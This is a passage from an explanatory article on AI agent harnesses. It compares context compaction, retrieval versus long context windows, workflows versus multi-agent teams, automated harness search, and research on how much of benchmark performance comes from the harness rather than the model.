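The same study saved the full history to a file before each compaction, so nothing was permanently lost. This did not consistently beat an ordinary summary, perhaps because an agent has to realise that something is missing before it will look for it. Lost facts may not be the only problem. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) repeatedly sampled an agent's next action from the same point in a task, with recent steps either kept in full or folded into the summary. Folding them in distorted the agent's decisions, but the experiment could not fully separate the effect of missing information from that of a misleading account of progress or poor use of the information that remained.

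Agents can also keep notes in files, such as a list of finished and remaining steps. Compaction leaves these notes unchanged. Anthropic describes a Claude model that kept maps and running totals while playing Pokémon for thousands of steps, and used them to resume after each context reset. But notes contain only what the agent chose to record, and they can become outdated. If an agent fixes a login test but doesn't update a note that says "Login test still failing", the note will mislead it later.

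Memory systems apply the same idea across conversations. The system in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) stores short facts and can retrieve some of the original messages behind them. On 841 open-domain questions, it scored 79.7% and ordinary retrieval from past conversations scored 80.3%, a difference of about five questions, but the system used about a third less context. Retrieving more of the original messages, with a small change to the scoring, raised its accuracy by 1.7 points, though this could be chance. An extracted fact takes up less space than the original message but can leave out the conditions under which it was true, as when "prefers morning meetings" may have applied only during one project.

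### Whether long context windows make retrieval unnecessary

GPT-5.5 accepts 1.05 million tokens, enough for several long books. If the whole handbook fits, the harness can insert all of it without the splitting, indexing and ranking that could lose the exception.

Hamilton and colleagues tested this with 162 questions and the manuals for three machines, about 248,000 tokens in total. Two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and nano, answered 73.1% correctly with every manual in the context and 65.4% with passages from vector search. Response times were similar, but using the full manuals cost 26 times as much per question, 11.8 cents against 0.45. That is about $1.50 for each additional correct answer, a low price if a wrong answer could injure someone but a high one for casual questions. Judging by their figures, the researchers paid full price for every token, whereas providers usually charge less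 for text repeated from an earlier request. With a 90% discount on the manuals, the ratio would fall from 26 to about 3.

*Beyond the Context Window* found a larger gap on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents. Full text scored 58.4% and simple retrieval 41.2%. A router that used retrieval for most questions and sent 18.2% to the long-context model scored 56.9%, at 70.7% lower cost. Weaker models may not benefit from the full text in the same way. In *LongR* (2026), simple retrieval slightly raised a small model's score on the same test, from 32.99 to 34.59. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) concludes that long context works better when the evidence is spread evenly across many documents, and that retrieval works better when the evidence is in a few places that the search can find.

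The objection therefore holds for collections that fit in the window, if the model reads long inputs well and the cost is acceptable. Many collections are too large, such as the biggest project in the test by Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues, which has about 861,000 lines of Python. At ten tokens a line, that is more than eight times GPT-5.5's window. The comparisons by Hamilton and colleagues and in *Beyond the Context Window* also used one-pass retrieval, which is weaker than an agent that can search again.

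A larger context window still makes retrieval easier, because the search no longer has to pick out the exact paragraph. Hamilton and colleagues suggest identifying the machine first, then loading the relevant sections of its manual. For the handbook, the search would only need to find the chapter on leave, and the model would receive the rule and its exception together.

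## Fixed workflows, free-running agents and teams of agents

A harness can fix the order of the work, as in a workflow, or let the model choose it, as in an agent. Anthropic's 2024 guide for developers, *Building effective agents*, drew this distinction and recommended starting with the simplest design that works. It said that one call to a model with retrieval and a few examples is enough for many applications.

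Suppose a town council has received 400 letters about a proposed bus lane. It needs a report that counts the letters for and against, sets out the main arguments and checks the facts they rely on. A workflow could extract the arguments from each letter, count them and draft the report. Every letter goes through the same steps, so the cost is predictable, and if the count is wrong, a clerk can find the step that caused the error. But if a resident attaches a 60-page traffic study and nobody wrote a step for attachments, the workflow will ignore it.

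An agent could open the study, notice that its figures differ from the council's and look for the original counts. But it might check three claims in one run and thirty in the next, so the cost and the result vary. The agent's log records what it did, but a clerk who approves one run learns little about what the agent will do in the next. Many systems therefore combine the two designs, for instance by using an agent for the fact-checking step of a fixed workflow.

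### Six patterns for one task

The council could organise the work in several ways:

- In *chaining*, each call works on the output of the one before. The first call lists the arguments in each letter, the second groups them and the third writes the report. Between calls, ordinary code can check that no letter is missing.
- In *routing*, a first step sorts the letters. Legal objections go to a strong model and one-line petitions to a cheap one. A letter sent the wrong way gets the wrong treatment from then on.
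- With *parallel attempts and a vote*, the model labels each letter "for", "against" or "unclear" five times, and the code keeps the most common label.
- With a *generator and a reviewer*, one call drafts the report and another compares it with the letters and returns its objections. This helps only if the reviewer can recognise a bad draft and the generator can act on the criticism.
- With a *planner and an executor*, one call writes a complete plan and others carry it out. A councillor can read the plan before any work starts, but the planner may not yet know about the traffic study.
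- A *lead agent with helpers* reads the letters, discovers what the residents dispute, and sends one helper to the traffic data, another to the accident records and a third to the law on bus lanes.

Chaining, routing, voting and reviewing are workflows if code sets their steps in advance. A lead agent chooses its subtasks as it works, so it is an agent. A planner falls in between because the model chooses the steps, but only once.

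Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) reports that sequential steps, parallel work and a generator with a reviewer cover the vast majority of production uses. The company based this on its work with dozens of teams, which is useful experience but not a survey. Any fixed pattern also contains guesses about what the model cannot do unaided. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's later design for managed agents separates the model from the harness because such guesses go out of date.

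### When a team beats one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT, is the largest controlled comparison. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, as single agents and in four kinds of team, for 260 combinations in total. In an *independent* team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a *centralised* team, a lead agent assigns and checks the work. In a *decentralised* team, the agents debate with one another. A *hybrid* team has both a lead agent and some discussion. Prompts and tools were the same throughout, and each team had roughly the same total budget as a single agent.

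The table gives average success rates. Figures marked "about" follow from the percentage changes that the study reports.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information) | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
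| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but that average combines large gains on some tasks with large losses on others. A team helped with a question about a merger, where one agent read the regulatory news, another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. None had to wait for the others, and the lead agent could compare their findings. Teams did worse on PlanCraft, a test set in Minecraft. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and finished in three turns. A team had one agent handle the recipe, another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting. The extra messages used up a budget that averaged only 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt,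 so PlanCraft may overstate the harm for teams with a larger token budget.

The differences on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench mean little, because each combination attempted only 20 tasks there and the typical margin of error was 20 percentage points either way.

Kim and colleagues also suggest a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is plausible because a good agent leaves fewer mistakes to fix, while coordination takes as much work as before. But Workbench is an exception, and the effect behind the threshold was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for results on the same benchmark being related. Their full 20-parameter formula for predicting performance also did little better than a simpler one. It explained 37.3% of the variation in held-out results, while a version that used only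 the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0%.

The study's figures for how much errors multiply, 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones, are log-based estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

### Better teamwork or more computing

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans a search and creates helpers to carry out parts of it in parallel. In the company's internal tests, a team of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 agents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%, according to ZenML's *building production multi agent research systems with claude*. That gain is relative, so it could mean a rise from 40% to 76% or from 10% to 19%. Token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, and the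 system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* says such teams suit research with separate strands better than tightly connected work such as coding.

If tokens explain most of the variation, a single agent with the same allowance might do as well. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M a message that one team member writes from C for another. Then

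I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message cannot reveal more about the answer than the text it came from.

Tran and Kiela then gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of reasoning tokens for questions that require several facts, such as the birthplace of a film director's spouse. Across four models from 2025 or earlier, the single agent came first or tied statistically at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for useful reasoning. At 500 tokens, the average scores were 39.0% for one agent, 38.0% for a debate and 37.6% for a sequential team. On one of the two tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% alone and 66.0% in a sequential team, but the team produced more reasoning on the same nominal budget because it made several calls, and Gemini tended to stop well short of the budget in a single call.

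The inequality assumes that the agent makes full use of its context, which models often fail to do with long inputs. It also assumes that the team members learn nothing new, but a helper that searches the web brings back documents that the lead agent has never seen. A single agent could run the same searches, but it would have to fit all the results into one context.

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems that automatically design their own teams of agents with a single model that answers five times and takes the majority answer. The single model usually did as well or better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which some teams improved the results of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

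The researchers then built a task that ought to suit a team. Each question contains long tables of share prices and several investors' trades, and asks which investor reached a given profit first. GPT-5 scored 57.0% with five votes, and the best automatic team scored 6 points higher. A pipeline the researchers designed themselves scored 96.5% at a similar cost to voting. One call turns the question into a structured form, others look up the prices for each investor and calculate the profits, and ordinary code dispatches the calls and picks the winner.

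The winning "multi-agent system" is a fixed workflow by the definitions used here. Its designers also wrote the task, so the 96.5% result shows what a good division of labour can achieve, but a typical developer shouldn't expect to match it. The result also depended on the model. The same pipeline raised the open model GPT-OSS-120B only from 26.1% to 36.1%, and didn't help GPT-4o, which kept making mistakes in the lookups and sums.

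### Why splitting a task helps or hurts

Splitting a task gives each agent a shorter context but forces agents to pass on summaries, which can leave things out. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, turn this trade-off into a calculation. They measure unreliability as the negative logarithm of the probability of success, so that the losses from separate steps add up. In the simplest version, each step adds k tokens to the context, and each token raises the loss per step by λ. A handover costs h, and its summary takes up s tokens. A chain of fresh agents, each doing one step, beats a single agent when the number of steps L satisfies

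L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger. With 400 tokens per transaction, a 300-token summary, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02, the right-hand side is 21.5. One agent should therefore handle up to 21 transactions, and a chain of agents does better from 22 onwards. Handing over after every transaction is still wasteful. The best number of steps per agent on a long task is about √(2h/λk), which here is between four and five.

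These values are illustrative, but Anchan and Sen also tested the idea on a real ledger task with a small open model, gpt-oss-20b. From separate measurements of the model's decline with longer contexts and the loss from a handover, they predicted that splitting the task would beat using a single agent from 10 steps. It did so at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with a success rate within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They tested nothing shorter than 20 steps, so they confirmed that splitting wins on long tasks but not that the change occurs at 10 steps. If accuracy does not fall as the context grows, λ is zero and the single agent always wins, so models that handle long contexts better should need less splitting.

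In this model, one agent that clears its context between independent parts of a task gets as much of this benefit as a team that divides up the parts. Teams are also faster, because helpers can work at the same time.

The harm from handovers depends on whether anyone checks what passes between agents. Suppose one helper in the council's team misreads the daily traffic count as weekly. A lead agent would catch the error by comparing the figure with the original table. Without that check, if the next agent uses the figure to estimate delays and a third writes about those delays, the final report may contain nothing that reveals the original mistake.

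Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, drew up the best-known classification of such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They studied 150 logs closely, identified 14 kinds of failure, and assembled more than 1,600 labelled logs from seven systems. They put the failures into three groups: faulty design, such as an agent that ignores its assigned role; poor coordination, such as an agent that disregards another's message; and missing or inadequate checks.

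*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an early version of the data attributed 42% of failures to design, 37% to coordination and 21% to checking. *Maat* (2026) reports that these frequencies changed in a later revision. The models were also of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, so the shares are weak evidence about current products. A lone agent can also ignore its instructions or skip a check, so only the coordination failures can clearly be attributed to teamwork.

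*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases in which errors went uncaught. In one, the later stages of a pipeline gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found any real evidence. In the other, agents reviewed one another's answers and dropped a correct minority view under pressure to agree. Answers therefore still need to be checked against the source, even after agents have discussed them.

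Adding agents also increases the number of messages. Single agents in the Google-led study took 7.2 turns on average, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. The researchers concluded that with more than three or four agents on a fixed budget, each has too little left for reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the most efficient team size for building applications at about eight agents, but it measures efficiency by tokens per agent. Customers pay for total tokens, which kept rising with every agent added.

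### Votes with shared mistakes

Voting needs no division of labour, but it does need voters that make different mistakes. Suppose each voter is wrong 20% of the time. Anchan and Sen use a simple model in which, with probability ρ, all the voters give the same answer for the same reason, and otherwise they answer independently. If B(N) is the probability that most of N independent voters are wrong, the vote fails with probability

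0.2ρ + (1 − ρ)B(N)

| Shared answers (ρ) | One voter | 5 voters | 25 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 9.3% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 17.2% | 16.0% |

When half the answers are shared, five voters reduce the error rate by about a third, and adding more voters can't bring it below 10%. The exact limit depends on how the voters' mistakes are related.

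Having different models vote on an answer helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Replacing weak models with strong ones in a vote therefore lowers each model's error rate but makes the remaining errors more alike.

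In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but with 15 models and only a few options, some of those right answers will have been luck. Using the best model alone would have worked better here than taking a vote of all 15, but a user needs a set of questions with known answers to find out which model is best.

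### Automated search for better harnesses

Developers usually improve a harness by reading logs of failed runs and changing a prompt, a tool or a rule. A model can do some of this work. In ADAS, one of the systems that Jwalapuram and colleagues tested, a model writes code for a new arrangement of agents. ADAS then runs that code on practice tasks and adds the score to an archive that guides the next attempt. Two later projects, Meta-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering, apply the same idea to the harness itself, including its tools and how it handles context.

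Zhang and colleagues report that Agentic Harness Engineering raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a newer version of the command-line benchmark, from 69.7% to 77.0% without changing the model. They list 76.4% for Meta-Harness on the same benchmark but give no starting score, so it's unclear how much its search added.

A gain of 7.3 points is useful if it carries over to other work, but a search can produce a similar gain by luck. If a program tries 20 versions of a harness on 100 tasks, and every version has a 70% chance of solving each task, the best of the 20 will score about 78% on average, even though none is better than the others. Real scores vary less, because an agent solves some tasks every time and never solves others, and repeated runs reduce the noise further. The search can also find changes that really help, but only on the benchmark, such as a note about a software package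 that several of its tasks use.

Jwalapuram and colleagues saw signs that some of ADAS's apparent improvements were due to chance, because its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions often peaked early and then fell. Seven of the 14 final designs from AFlow, a similar system, were a simple form of voting that ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. Four of those seven did worse than the ordinary five-vote method. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) adds that systems of this kind can settle on different team structures depending on their training data and on chance, so it reports three separate training runs for each setting.

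Zhang and colleagues say that harnesses from Agentic Harness Engineering also work with models from other families. That makes it less likely that the search merely exploited one model's quirks, but a harness fitted to the benchmark's tasks could also work across models. A stronger check is to freeze the harness and compare it with the original on tasks that were not used in the search.

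## How much of performance comes from the harness

A new harness can raise a fixed model's score by several points. In 2026, several research groups compared this gain with the gain from running a new model in the same harness, and their results conflict. In one set of tests the harness mattered almost eight times as much as the model, while in others the model mattered several times as much.

### Three models in three harnesses

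The ratio of almost eight comes from Zhang and colleagues, who published it in May 2026. They write B(M, H) for the benchmark score of model M in harness H, and define

HV(M) = Var_H[B(M, H)]

MV(H) = Var_M[B(M, H)]

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely scores spread. *Harness variance* (HV) is the variance in one model's scores when only the harness changes, and *model variance* (MV) is the variance in scores within one harness when only the model changes.

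The researchers designed three harnesses and ran three models on 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, twice in each harness. The minimal harness kept the whole history in the context, passed on raw error messages and never retried a failed tool call. The improved harness condensed old steps, offered fewer tools, explained errors and retried failed calls. The full harness also made the model check its own steps, validated the output and could return to an earlier state after a mistake.

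| Harness | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 | Model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 55.0% | 52.0% | 52.5% | 1.72 |
| Improved | 58.5% | 59.0% | 56.5% | 1.17 |
| Full | 63.5% | 60.5% | 65.5% | 4.22 |
| Harness variance | 12.17 | 13.72 | 29.56 | |

GPT-5.4, for example, averaged 59.0%. Its three scores differ from that average by 4, 0.5 and 4.5 points, so their variance, the mean of the squared differences, is 12.17. The three harness variances average 18.48 and the three model variances average 2.37, which gives the ratio of 7.8.

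Squaring makes the contrast look larger than it is in points. The square roots of the two averages are 4.3 and 1.5 points, a ratio of 2.8, which is still a large difference. All three models used fewer tokens in the full harness than in the minimal one, with GPT-5.4 falling from 18.9 million to 10.0 million, so the better results did not come from using more text. According to the logs, the improved harness reduced malformed requests and repeated searches, while the full one often caught repairs that fixed the bug but broke something else.

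The models' ranking also changed with the harness. In six of nine comparisons, one model beat the other in one harness but lost to it in another. But three of these reversals depend on a gap of half a point, or one attempt in 200.

### The choice of models

Zhang and colleagues picked these models because they had almost the same scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). Models chosen for their similar scores will usually have low model variance. The researchers acknowledge this and limit their thesis to long tasks and leading models of comparable ability, but people who quote the ratio can easily leave out that restriction.

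Adding one much weaker model to the grid would have reversed the result. If an older model had scored 20 points below the average of the other three in every harness, the average model variance would have risen from 2.37 to about 77, roughly four times the harness variance, which would have stayed at about 18. A gap of just over nine points would have made the two variances equal. Gaps of 20 points are common between models released within a year of each other. For example, Guo and colleagues list scores in Mini-SWE-agent, the harness of about 100 lines, of 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later.

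Studies with a wider range of models find larger effects from the model. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, Mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the weakest model passed 10 to 15 and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 to 38. By the same calculation as for the three-by-three grid, the model variance is about 22 times the harness variance. Without the strongest and weakest models, it is about three times.

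Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, tested five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. They split each score into separate parts:

B(M, H) = μ + α_M + β_H + γ_MH + ε

Here μ is the overall average, α_M the effect of the model, β_H the effect of the harness, γ_MH the *interaction* (how well a given model suits a given harness), and ε the variation between repeated runs. The model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and repeated runs for 18%. When the averages in the grid of GLM, GPT and Kimi are split the same way, the harness accounts for about 88% of the variance, the interaction for just under 10% and the model for 3%.

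This method also clears up an ambiguity in the simpler one. HV and MV both contain the interaction, so a high HV can mean that one harness is better for every model or that different models do best in different harnesses.

In the medical tests, the ratio of harness variance to model variance ranged from 0.18 for calculating clinical scores to 0.64 for finding facts in long patient histories. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the second figure using the same tasks and harnesses but only three of their five models, it rose to 1.45, and the harness appeared to matter more than the model.

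The largest of these comparisons, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), covers 54 benchmarks. It tested eight models, from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, in a common harness called Terminus-2 and in each vendor's own harness. After adjusting for differences in benchmark difficulty, it found a gap of about 45 points between the best and worst models and about 9 points between the best and worst harnesses.

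None of these results refutes the thesis about closely matched models, because all three studies included models of very unequal ability. A company choosing among the current leaders may well gain more from improving its harness than from switching models. But the ratio of 7.8 cannot support a general claim that the model contributes little.

### The harness used for comparison

The ratio also depends on how weak the worst harness is. Without the minimal harness, which had no retries and no output checks, the ratio falls from 7.8 to 3.3.

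*AM-Bench* (2026) contains a more extreme case. It measures how often agents ask for clarification when a task is vague, rather than whether they succeed. The rate had a standard deviation of 7.4 points across four harnesses and 3.9 points across models. But one harness, NullClaw, accounted for 98.9% of the harness variance. Without it, the standard deviation was 0.9 points across harnesses and 2.7 points across models.

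The most often quoted large effect of changing the harness for a single model is 28 percentage points, from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026). Starace registered the hypotheses and design before collecting any data, which guards against picking a favourable analysis afterwards. Five models answered 139 GAIA questions, three times each, in three harnesses: a ReAct loop, a planner followed by an executor, and a team of a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with the team.

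Those scores exclude attempts that failed because of a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's service. In the main analysis, which counted such attempts as wrong, the gap was 14 points for Opus and ranged from 6 to 20 for the other four models. The fault occurred when the model fetched web pages, so the excluded attempts may have been on harder questions, and the true gap for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points.

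The cause of the gap is also uncertain. Unlike the other two harnesses, the ReAct loop had a browser instead of a search tool and lacked a text editor. The other two had identical tools, and Starace estimated nearly the same advantage over ReAct for both when Opus was the model. The advantage could therefore come from the tools, from planning or from both. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, and a separate planning step is likely to help most when the model cannot plan at length.

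In February 2026, METR compared working harnesses and found no clear difference. It measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a ReAct loop, and that of GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. Triframe is METR's own harness, in which copies of the model propose and rate each action. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly resampled its data and recalculated the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

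Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens hardly changed its result. However, people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, and METR ran them with no user present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help. METR also used the general version of GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had trained for Codex, which might have done better.

A vendor's own harness doesn't reliably help its model in other tests either. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested five model families on 570 cases, both in their vendors' harnesses and in Inspect, a general testing framework. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in its vendor's harness than in Inspect, while GLM scored 6.8 points lower. The differences for Claude, GPT and Qwen were too small to distinguish from zero.

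Large effects usually have a specific cause, such as a lack of space in the context window. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compares two versions of one harness. One version shortened old tool results as the context filled up and stepped in when the agent stalled. With a context window of 20,480 tokens, these changes raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a large window, the two versions had similar results on two of three benchmarks.

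Harnesses also score differently because some fail more often to deliver an answer. In Wang and colleagues' tests of clinical calculation and patient histories, the share of attempts that produced a usable answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 points. On questions that every harness answered, scores mostly differed by only 2 to 6 points. With one model, the ZeroClaw harness ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculation.

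Liu and Han traced their clearest harness effect to a similar fault. With one of Alibaba's Qwen models, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on a set of 445 tasks. When the model's output reached its maximum length, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed.

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which covers 66 pairings of model and harness, gives a related explanation. Models start almost all repairs of their own mistakes themselves, so the result often depends on whether the harness reports a failure in a form the model can use. If this is right, a developer can gain a lot by removing an obstacle such as a missing tool, a full context or an unhelpful error message, but much less by switching between harnesses that already handle these problems.

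### Repeated runs and best entries

An agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, so part of any measured difference is chance. Liu and Han therefore used repeated runs as a baseline. On the 45 hard tasks, running the same harness again changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%.

A single run can mislead, even on hundreds of tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, Mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a gap that passed the usual test of statistical significance. Anyone who saw only the second run would have reported a harness effect. Claude Code and Mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models, although Claude Code sends far more instructions with every call.

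The repeated runs of Zhang and colleagues agree surprisingly well compared with these results, with none of the nine pairs differing by more than one task in 100. On the larger set, 6% to 8% of DeepSeek's outcomes changed between runs, and at that rate gaps of two or three tasks in 100 would be common. The gains of 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal to the full harness are too large to be noise, but some of the differences between models may be noise.

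Public leaderboards show larger harness effects than most of the controlled tests. Guo and colleagues found 20 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with results in at least three harnesses, and the median gap between a model's best and worst result was 13.6 points. *How good is your harness?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, presents a statistical method for separating the harness's effect from the model's on the same benchmark. It concludes that picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model, and that some harnesses suit some models better than others.

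The gain from picking the best harness differs from the average effect of changing the harness. It grows with the number of candidates, partly because the top result among many tends to be lucky. Public entries can also differ in prompts, versions and budgets, and developers can tune a harness to the benchmark before submitting it. A 13.6-point gap between the best and worst entries is therefore compatible with METR's finding that two well-made harnesses perform alike.

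### Accuracy and cost

The choice of harness can greatly change how many tokens an agent uses without changing its accuracy much. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses, running each combination once on 50 command-line tasks. Switching harnesses changed a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, compared with 4 to 10 points for switching models within a harness. Only the largest gap between harnesses came close to statistical significance. But the coding agent OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another agent, Goose.

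Much of that factor of 40 may come from how the harnesses count tokens. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose reported 28,142 tokens per solved task and solved 48% of the tasks, which works out to about 13,500 tokens per attempt. Attempts averaged 18 turns, so each turn used about 750 tokens. That is too few for a harness that has to resend its instructions and the history every turn. Liu and Han count about 800 tokens in even Mini-SWE-agent's instructions and tool description. Goose's total probably leaves out text that OpenCode's includes, and Vats and Golev themselves list token accounting among the likely causes. In four of the six pairings, their counts of solved tasks also differ by one or two from the numbers their pass rates imply.

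Liu and Han avoided the problem by calculating the cost of each run from the tokens it used and a single price list for each model. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. With that model, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

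A harness that sends less text per call can still use more tokens in total. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with each call, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it averaged 104 steps, compared with 141 for Mini-SWE-agent. Because each step resends a growing history, Mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three harnesses.

*Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, reports the largest cost differences. They analysed public results for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost. In the most extreme cases, switching from a general harness to one designed for the benchmark gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

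They also found that harnesses explained more of the variation in their data than models did. But their calculation first removed the variation associated with cost and with the benchmark. Stronger models usually cost more to run, so this step credited some of the models' contribution to cost. Most of the specialised harnesses appeared on only one benchmark, and the comparisons used one general harness as the baseline. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, a baseline without tools would have made the other harnesses look far better.

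Harnesses can thus change cost a great deal while barely changing accuracy in the same set of runs. A company that runs thousands of tasks a day may care more about a threefold difference in cost than about two points of accuracy. But the cost difference is weak evidence that harnesses let AI do work it could not do before.

### Differences at one date and growth over time

All these comparisons are between systems available at roughly the same time, so by themselves they don't explain why scores rose from one year to the next.

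Suppose that good harnesses produced scores 20 points higher than bad ones in both 2024 and 2026, while better models raised every score by 25 points between those years. The differences between harnesses would be large in both years but would have contributed nothing to the increase. Conversely, if every developer added automatic testing in the same month, all scores would rise because of the harness, yet the variance between harnesses could be zero.

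A thought experiment helps to separate the two. Imagine a programmer who can have either a leading model of 2024 in the best available harness or a much newer model in a bare loop. If harnesses drove most of the progress since then, the old model should win. Results that Guo and colleagues collected for SWE-bench Verified come close to this test:

| Harness | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 or 4.5 |
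|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with tools | 49.0% | 72.4% | 73.2% (Opus 4) |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 70.4% | 77.6% (Opus 4.5) |
| PatchPilot | 53.6% | – | – |
| Mini-SWE-agent | – | 64.9% | 76.8% (Opus 4.5) |

PatchPilot scored highest of the harnesses listed for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus 4.5 in the tiny Mini-SWE-agent beat that combination by 23 points. With the same harness, SWE-agent with tools, Opus 4 scored 73.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is about seven months older, scored 49.0%. Switching from SWE-agent to OpenHands made less difference, adding 4 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and losing 2 with Sonnet 4.

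These public results don't come from a single controlled experiment. Opus 4.5 used extended reasoning for its 76.8%, and a run with medium reasoning scored 74.4%. The table also has no result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a late-2026 harness. Such a harness might do better than PatchPilot, but it would have to add more than 20 points to close the gap.

On WebArena, a test of using websites, an older model can beat a newer one if it has a better harness. GPT-4o scored 54.6% in WebOperator, a specialised harness, while the much newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 51.2% in BrowserGym, a general browser interface. In a specialised harness of its own, Gemini 3 Pro scored 71.6%. Whether a better harness can make up for an older model therefore depends on the task. A coding model can do a lot with a plain command line, whereas finding the right button on a web page depends more on how the harness presents the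 page.

Even testing all four combinations of old and new model and harness does not give a unique way to divide the credit between them. Suppose again that the old model completes 50% of tasks in the old harness and 65% in the new one, while the new model completes 70% and 80%. The total gain is 30 points. If the model change is counted first, the model contributes 20 points and the harness 10, a third of the gain. If the harness change is counted first, each contributes 15 points, so the harness accounts for half.

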